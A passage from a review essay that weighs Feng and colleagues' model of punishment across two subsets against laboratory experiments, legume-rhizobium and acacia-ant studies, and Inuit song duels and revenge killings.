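Only 20 people played in the two-against-two network and 16 in the complete one. The estimated difference in contributions between the networks is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 6 tokens either way, a quarter of the endowment, so the experiment could have missed a substantial fall in contributions. The evidence for a gap in earnings is stronger, because the gap remains significant after allowing for lasting differences between individuals. Carpenter and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment that found equally high contributions in the same two networks.

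The process in these sessions differed from replicator dynamics. Each subset had at most ten people, so one person changing their mind moved its share of cooperators by at least ten percentage points. Participants chose their own starting contributions, and they could not copy the most successful players because they did not learn what others finally earned.

Participants could, however, think ahead and react to fines. Stable differences between them accounted for about two thirds of the variation in contributions that the network and the round did not explain, which suggests that many people arrived with a habit and kept to it. Experiments of 15, 20 or 50 rounds can show how people respond to a punishment rule, but not which strategies would survive generations of imitation or inheritance.

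### Punishing only one's own side

If players can fine only members of their own subset, the equations for the two subsets are independent, so cooperation in one cannot raise cooperation in the other. *Monitoring and punishment* (2018) reports an experiment in which players contributed more and punished more when they had more opportunities to punish. Some of the groups of four were split into two pairs, and players could fine only the other member of their pair. All four members still shared one pool, stayed together for 20 rounds and saw everyone's contributions.

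These groups contributed 37% of their tokens, compared with 65% where everyone could fine everyone and 31% where nobody could fine anyone. The pairs also had less power to punish, because each player faced one possible punisher instead of three. To check whether this explained the result, the experimenters let some pairs impose larger fines, so that a player could lose as much as in the undivided groups. Contributions rose only to 42%, which suggests that who can punish whom matters separately from the amount of punishment. Feng and colleagues' comparison lacks this kind of control.

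Unlike players in the model, those in the four-person groups adjusted their contributions to the other pair's as well as their partner's, although the other pair could not fine them. A defecting pair could therefore discourage a cooperative one.

Contributions were 55% under cross-subset punishment and 37% under own-subset punishment. This suggests an advantage for cross-subset punishment, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare directly. Carpenter and colleagues' players met new people each round, had two possible punishers and saw only the contributions of those they could fine. In *Fragmented Networks and Sustainable Cooperation in Public Good Experiments*, Caisl (2013) varied both the flow of information and the opportunities to punish, and concluded that the degree of network fragmentation matters a great deal. A clean test would give the same participants the same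 information and the same number of possible punishers, and change only which subset the punishers belonged to.

### Strong and weak punishers

Feng and colleagues claim that cooperation collapses when the two subsets punish unequally. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested unequal power in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 120 people in London. Half the players were strong and half weak. A player who punished lost 1 unit, and the partner lost 4 units if the punisher was strong or 1 if the punisher was weak. Each person played two 50-round games, one with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other type. Players could also opt out of a round.

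With two players, anyone who punishes must punish the other side. Defecting earned 2 units more than cooperating whatever the partner did. If cooperators always fined defectors, a strong player's fine would therefore be enough to deter a weak partner, but a weak player's fine would never deter anyone. The model with fixed strategies would predict defection in mixed pairs, because the strong player would defect and then have no reason to fine a defecting partner. People behaved quite differently:

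| Player and partner | Cooperated | Cooperators who fined a defecting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak with weak | 70% | 25% |
| Weak with strong | 77% | 31% |
| Strong with weak | 78% | 59% |
| Strong with strong | 84% | 39% |

Mixed pairs cooperated about as much as other pairs. Even pairs of weak players, who could not deter each other, cooperated in 70% of the rounds that both chose to play.

Cooperation seems to have come mostly from repeated contact. A player who had defected switched to cooperation 48% of the time if the partner had cooperated in that round, and 10% of the time if the partner had defected too. Fines did not make this switch more likely. Weak players who had defected against a cooperative partner returned to cooperation 35% of the time after a fine and 43% without one. When both players were strong, the figures were 22% after a fine and 71% without. Players sometimes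 retaliated against strong punishers, but never against weak ones.

Bone and colleagues conclude that punishment did not promote cooperation. Their test compares fined defectors with unfined ones, so it leaves out players whom the threat of a fine kept from defecting. Both strong and weak players cooperated more with a strong partner than with a weak one, which suggests that the threat may have had some effect. But weak players opted out of 19% of rounds with a strong partner, and the cooperation rates exclude those rounds, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

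One possible explanation for the failure of punishment in the first experiment is that cooperation was all or nothing, so a player already willing to return a partner's cooperation could not respond to a fine by giving more. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up that removed this limit. In it, 120 new players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds, and whoever stopped first received a bonus of 6 units. A strong player's fine was now 6 units. Players again cooperated more with strong partners, and fines from strong players again did not increase cooperation.

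Unequal power to punish reduced cooperation in the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which students could cooperate, defect or punish. Cooperation was 63% when each player could fine the other 2 points, and 50% when one of them could impose a fine of 4. Fines were heavier on average in the unequal version, so weaker punishment cannot explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues report that cooperation fell among pairs of friends but not among pairs of strangers. Half the choices were still cooperative, whereas Feng and colleagues describe a collapse of cooperation.

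Reuben and Riedl cite an earlier public goods experiment with larger groups, in which unequal punishing power made no difference to cooperation as long as the average power was the same. This fits the earlier comparison of unequal punishers with evenly matched ones and is more evidence against a general need for symmetry.

Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) showed in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* that inequality among punishers can even help. In each round, one randomly chosen member of a group of four could steal half of what each of the other three had. Any of the three could then pay to restore everybody's money, and one payer was enough. From the sixteenth round, the thief also paid a penalty if someone did this.

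In some groups the three potential punishers had equal costs, and in others one of them could act slightly more cheaply. The difference gave the group a way to settle who should act without discussing it:

| Cost of punishing | Potential punishers | Thefts that at least one person punished | Theft rate once the penalty applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the punisher recovers | Equal | 44% | 63% |
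| More than the punisher recovers | One cheaper | 60% | 41% |
| Less than the punisher recovers | Equal | 73% | 39% |
| Less than the punisher recovers | One cheaper | 81% | 21% |

The player for whom punishing was cheaper did most of the punishing, even when punishing cost more than it recovered. It was also less common in these groups for two people to pay to punish the same theft. Differences between punishers therefore make it easier to solve the problem that Carpenter and colleagues suspected in the complete network, that nobody knows who will punish or how strongly.

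### Insiders and outsiders

The networks in these experiments prevented players from punishing their own side, so the results don't show whether people would choose to spare it. They might do the opposite if each group has its own public good, because a punisher then benefits only from disciplining insiders. This reason doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues' game, where both subsets share one pool and a defector from either reduces a punisher's payoff by the same amount.

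Zhang and colleagues' second experiment included a weak form of this contrast, since each student played 50 rounds with a close friend and 50 with a stranger. Students punished in 8.5% of rounds with friends and 11.7% with strangers, but they also defected less often against friends, in 30% of rounds compared with 54%. That is roughly 28 punishments per 100 defections among friends and 22 among strangers, so students do not appear to have been more lenient toward friends who defected. These figures should be treated with caution because the published rates for the three choices add up to 110% for friends and 107% for strangers.

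In *Parochial altruism in humans*, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) studied real social groups, namely indigenous communities in Papua New Guinea. An impartial observer could punish someone who had harmed another person by breaking a social norm. The observer, the violator and the victim could belong to the same group or to different ones.

In Papua New Guinea, punishers protected victims from their own group much more than victims from outside, whichever group the violator came from. This contradicts the assumption behind cross-subset punishment, in which only the defector's group matters. In a public goods game with mixed groups, a defector from either subset harms everyone, including members of the punisher's own subset, so people who behaved this way would have reason to punish defectors from both subsets.

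The violators' expectations fit the model better. They expected leniency from punishers of their own group, and Bernhard and colleagues report that norm violations were more common when the violator and the punisher came from the same group. Cross-subset punishment similarly leaves defectors unpunished by members of their own subset.

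## Observations from nature and human societies

Feng and colleagues argue that punishment across a divide also arises outside the laboratory, where no experimenter decides who can punish whom. Their examples are acacia trees and the ants that live on them, the song duels of the Inuit, and managers and their staff.

The workplace example has the least support. Feng and colleagues cite research on abusive supervisors and on employees who retaliate, but retaliating against abuse is different from fining someone for failing to contribute. They also write, without citing a source, that managers and staff both behave more responsibly when each group supervises the other about equally.

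### Ants that live on acacias

In Mexico and Central America, several species of ant live only on acacias. *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* (2012) describes how the trees provide hollow thorns for nesting, nectar for the workers, and small bodies rich in protein and fat for the larvae, while the ants patrol the tree and attack its enemies. Other ant species take the food and housing without defending the tree.

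According to Feng and colleagues, trees give less to ants that defend poorly, and ants prune the parts of a tree that feed them least. They cite two field studies of African acacias, which examine which parts of the trees the ants defend and how the number of ants affects browsing, growth and reproduction. Such evidence can show that trees benefit from having ants. To show punishment, a study would also have to establish that a tree gives less food because its ants have failed to defend it.

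Ordinary damage could look like a sanction. If caterpillars strip a branch, it has fewer leaves to make nectar, so its ants go hungry even if the tree treats all ants alike. To distinguish a sanction from the effects of damage, a researcher could remove the ants from some branches, keep leaf-eating insects off by other means, and see whether the undamaged branches still produce less food for ants. Pruning by ants is also ambiguous, because they might gain from removing a branch for reasons unrelated to how well it feeds them, such as keeping out a rival colony.

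*Reduced Responsiveness to Volatile Signals Creates a Modular Reward Provisioning* (2018) considers how a host could cut rewards to particular partners. A host with different partners on different parts does best to adjust the rewards on each part separately. Fig trees, for example, drop figs whose wasps do not pollinate. A host that relies on passing visitors does better to raise rewards on all its parts to attract more of them. Ants that don't defend their acacia often share it with other colonies, and a shared tree could favor the colonies that defend it only by adjusting rewards part by part. But each branch might simply feed its ants from whatever it has, so differences in food between branches don't prove that the tree is punishing ants.

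### Soybeans in air without nitrogen

The evidence from legumes is stronger because researchers stopped one partner from cooperating and measured what followed. Soybeans, peas and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in lumps on their roots, known as nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. A strain that fixed little nitrogen could still live on the plant's carbon.

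In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues made a normally cooperative strain act like a cheat by replacing the air around soybean roots with argon and oxygen. They did this to whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules, and the bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. Measurements indicated that a reduced oxygen supply to the nodules was a possible mechanism.

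In the experiments on half the roots and on single nodules, the rest of the plant could still receive nitrogen, so a plant-wide nitrogen shortage is unlikely to explain the result. However, the bacteria were not real cheats, and a strain that saved energy by not fixing nitrogen might grow faster. If its rate of reproduction were halved in the same way, the energy saved would have to more than double that rate for cheating to be an advantage.

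Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that plants have to respond to small differences between strains if a strain can gain by fixing slightly less nitrogen than its competitors. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, report that plants do respond this way, punishing bacteria more heavily the less they cooperate.

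### Choice, punishment or thrift

A legume could also end up with mostly helpful bacteria by letting only some strains form nodules. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020) calls this partner selection and uses "sanctions" only for what a plant does to existing nodules, such as sending less carbon to those that fix little nitrogen. When several strains are available, legumes seem to form more and larger nodules with the strains they prefer, but the review finds it less clear whether they actively penalise the others.

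*Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* (2017) cites evidence that legumes select partners by turning away certain strains at an early stage, but describes it as unclear whether nitrogen fixation starts early enough to guide that choice. Selection among strains cannot explain the soybean result, because Kiers and colleagues used the same strain with and without nitrogen.

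It is harder to tell whether the soybeans were punishing the bacteria or just saving resources. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* (2023) acknowledges that nodules in nitrogen-free air soon stop growing, and that long exposure makes some of them age early and reduces the bacteria's reproduction. It treats "host sanction" as one interpretation of this and emphasises that the plant adjusts its nodules to its need for nitrogen. It also cites studies of soybeans and of *Medicago*, a relative of clover, in which mutant bacteria unable to fix nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less.

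*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) compared three ways of making nodules useless to the plant: mutant bacteria, nitrogen-free air and heavy nitrogen fertiliser. All three changed the nodules in ways interpreted in the study as signs of sanctioning. Fertiliser does not make the bacteria cheat, so a plant that no longer needs its bacteria seems to react much as it would to bacteria that do not supply nitrogen. This supports the economising interpretation, but the sanctioned nodules also showed signs of an active defence, which a plant would not obviously need just to save carbon.

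If failing to fix nitrogen halves the bacteria's reproduction, selection favours strains that fix it, whatever purpose the plant's response originally served.

A plant's sanctions can miss their target when two strains share a nodule. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, which could allow a strain that fixes little nitrogen to shelter beside a better one. *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) found that in shared nodules, the strain that fixed no nitrogen took up less space than the one that did. But the researchers could not detect this difference in plants that had spent three days with aphids.

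### Two species, two goods

In the model of Feng and colleagues, both subsets contribute to one pool and draw from it, whereas peas and their bacteria trade carbon for nitrogen (*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, 2026). *Controlling the reproductive fate of rhizobia* (Oono, Denison and Kiers, 2009) places the free-rider problem in legumes among the bacterial strains that share a plant. All the strains benefit when the plant has more nitrogen and photosynthesises more, but each might gain an advantage by contributing less. The plant is not a player in that game, much like the authority that fines companies in Nirjhor and Nakamaru's waste-treatment chain.

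Two species also cannot imitate each other, which fits the model because its equations compare members of a subset only with one another. The model's shared pool does not fit the two-species case, and replacing it changes the results. If subset A's contributions benefit only subset B, and B's only A, in groups of five drawn from two equal subsets, contributors no longer get back any of what they give.

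With a shared pool and r = 3, any fine above 0.2 makes full cooperation stable. With separate benefits, a lone defector saves the whole contribution of 1 and meets two punishers on average, so each fine must exceed 0.5. Raising r does not lower this threshold, because the extra benefit goes entirely to the other species.

Sanctions may benefit the individuals that carry them out, as in the model West, Kiers and colleagues developed in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*. A plant that stops feeding a useless nodule, for instance, has more carbon for its other nodules. If punishers in Feng and colleagues' cross-subset model gained from each defector they punished, instead of losing λ, second-order free riders would earn less than punishers and could not spread. Cooperation might even start from a few individuals. With a shared pool, r = 3 and equal subsets, a lone cooperator meets two defectors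 from the other subset on average, so a gain above 0.2 from each would make up for the 0.4 lost by contributing. The partnership between legumes and bacteria may therefore be stable because sanctions benefit the plant, a possibility the cross-subset model leaves out.

### Inuit song duels

Feng and colleagues take their Inuit example from a 1954 book by the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel, and describe duels in which the two sides took turns mocking each other in verse. Hoebel's earlier article, *Law-Ways of the Primitive Eskimos* (1941), collected reports of such duels from Alaska to Greenland. ("Eskimo" is an older name for the Inuit and related peoples.) The duels settled almost any grudge short of murder. All four disputes whose songs he quotes were over a wife.

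In a case from East Greenland, a man challenged another who had taken his third wife. The accused man was a poor singer, so his former stepson sang for him and accused the challenger of attempted murder. The challenger responded by ridiculing his opponent for an hour. He pretended to sew his opponent's mouth shut, then stuffed it with blubber.

Song duels were contests between individuals. They came closest to dividing people into subsets in West Greenland, where each singer's household learned his songs and backed him as a chorus, but these sides formed around a particular quarrel.

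The ridicule also did not single out wrongdoers. The audience chose the winner by its applause, and the winner gained prestige but no compensation. Hoebel calls right and wrong "immaterial" to the outcome, although a singer with true accusations had an advantage. A wronged husband who sang badly could lose, whereas in the model only defectors pay fines.

Briggs (2000), in *Conflict Management in a Modern Inuit Community*, also found that the most effective performance won. In her account, the songs were ambiguous, hid the real reason for the quarrel and allowed no rebuttal. The songs Hoebel quotes are blunter, and some are replies to others, so the custom may have varied. Both accounts present the duel as a way to ease tension. In several places the opponents had to be on good terms afterwards, and among the Iglulik of northern Canada they exchanged presents. Neither account describes one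 part of a population punishing free riders in another.

### Revenge and consent

Hoebel's material on murder is more relevant to punishment between communities. In most groups, a single killing was a private matter for the victim's relatives to avenge. If the killer lived in another community, they attacked a member of that community.

The anthropologist Franz Boas recorded a case in which Padlu, a man from a place called Padli, persuaded the wife of a man from Cumberland Sound to leave her husband. The husband came to take revenge, and Padlu shot him. The husband's brother came next, then another man from Cumberland Sound, and Padlu killed them both. The headman of a different community then travelled to Padli and asked every man there whether Padlu should die. They all agreed that he should, so the headman took Padlu hunting and shot him in the back.

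The agreement protected the executioner because, as Hoebel explains, nobody could avenge the killer once his own community, including any relatives there, had consented to his death. Sometimes the community asked a relative to carry out the sentence. In 1921, a headman killed his own brother at the request of 54 fellow villagers, because the brother had killed one man and wounded others in violent fits. Such agreement may not have been equally formal everywhere. *Eskimo Law in Light of Self and Group Interest* cites a researcher who found no legal structures above the family among the Caribou Inuit.

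A killing without consent could lead to many more. A family from the Netsilik region had settled among another people, the Asiagmiut, when a local man demanded the eldest son's wife. Three people died in the fighting that followed. The Asiagmiut then decided to kill the rest of the family so that nobody could take revenge. They killed the father, but one son escaped.

### Groups that police their own members

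Political scientists have based a theory of peace between ethnic groups on a similar contrast. People often know the reputations of individuals in their own group, but may know only the ethnicity of a stranger from another group. If a trader from group A cheats a customer from group B, the customer's friends may not be able to tell which member of A did it.

The theory describes two ways to deter the trader without help from the state. In a spiral, B's members would hold all of A responsible for an offence and A's members would respond in kind, so fear of this outcome keeps everyone honest. In in-group policing, B's members ignore the offence because they expect A's members to find and punish the culprit. Both arrangements can sustain themselves, and examples of each exist.

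A small calculation shows why policing has the advantage. Suppose two groups have 50 members each and each person makes one deal a day. An honest deal earns each side 1, cheating earns the cheat 2, and refusing to deal earns nothing. People punish a cheat by refusing to deal for the fewest whole days needed to make the cheat lose more than the extra 1 gained. The total loss includes the losses of everyone who misses out on a deal.

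| Who refuses to deal with whom | Days needed if 10% of deals cross the divide | Total loss | Days needed if 90% cross it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheat's own group refuses the cheat | 2 | 3.6 | 11 | 2.2 |
| The two groups refuse each other | 11 | 110 | 2 | 180 |
| The other group refuses only the cheat | 11 | 2.2 | 2 | 3.6 |

When the groups rarely deal with each other, policing deters the cheat in two days with little loss. A spiral takes 11 days, and the 99 people who did nothing wrong lose as much as the cheat does. Misunderstandings widen the gap, because an honest deal mistaken for cheating sets off the same punishment. Policing also requires no sacrifice from those who do it, because if everyone expects the offender to cheat during those two days, each person does best to refuse to deal with them.

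In-group policing is the reverse of cross-subset punishment and partly resembles own-subset punishment in the public goods model, where a collapse in one subset does not spread to the other. But people do not always police their own side. In the Papua New Guinea experiment, violators expected leniency from punishers in their own group.

### How the cross-subset model could reply

Feng and colleagues study the rule in the table's last row, under which the other side punishes only the individual offender. This takes little effort when outsiders can identify the offender, as they often can in a working group of five whose members see one another's contributions. Cross-subset punishment also works faster than policing when most dealings are between the two sides. Managers and staff, or buyers and sellers, might meet both conditions, while two ethnic groups that live apart would probably meet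 neither.

The model handles the danger of escalation less well, because it assumes that defectors pay their fines and never strike back, and that their friends never join in. Padlu, however, killed three men who came to punish him. If A's members treat the punishment of one of their own as an attack on all of them, the outcome in the last row of the table turns into the spiral above it. When 10% of deals cross the divide, a 2% chance of this doubles the expected loss from 2.2 to 4.4. Punishment by the offender's own group carries less of this risk, which is why the consent of the men of Padli mattered.

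Historical cases show that both kinds of punishment occur, but they are weak evidence that either one produced peace. Groups on good terms can more easily trust each other to deal with offenders, and a feud destroys that trust, so peace and policing would tend to occur together even if policing had no effect. Padlu's execution ended his own killings, but it is unclear from the story whether the feud would have continued without it or whether relations between the two communities improved. A better test would follow many communities before and after a change in who punishes whom.

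The soybean experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers changed the bacteria's behaviour themselves. The experiments show that failing to fix nitrogen lowers the bacteria's reproduction. To learn whether this keeps the bacteria cooperative, researchers would have to let them evolve for many generations, some on plants that penalise bacteria for not fixing nitrogen and some on plants that cannot.
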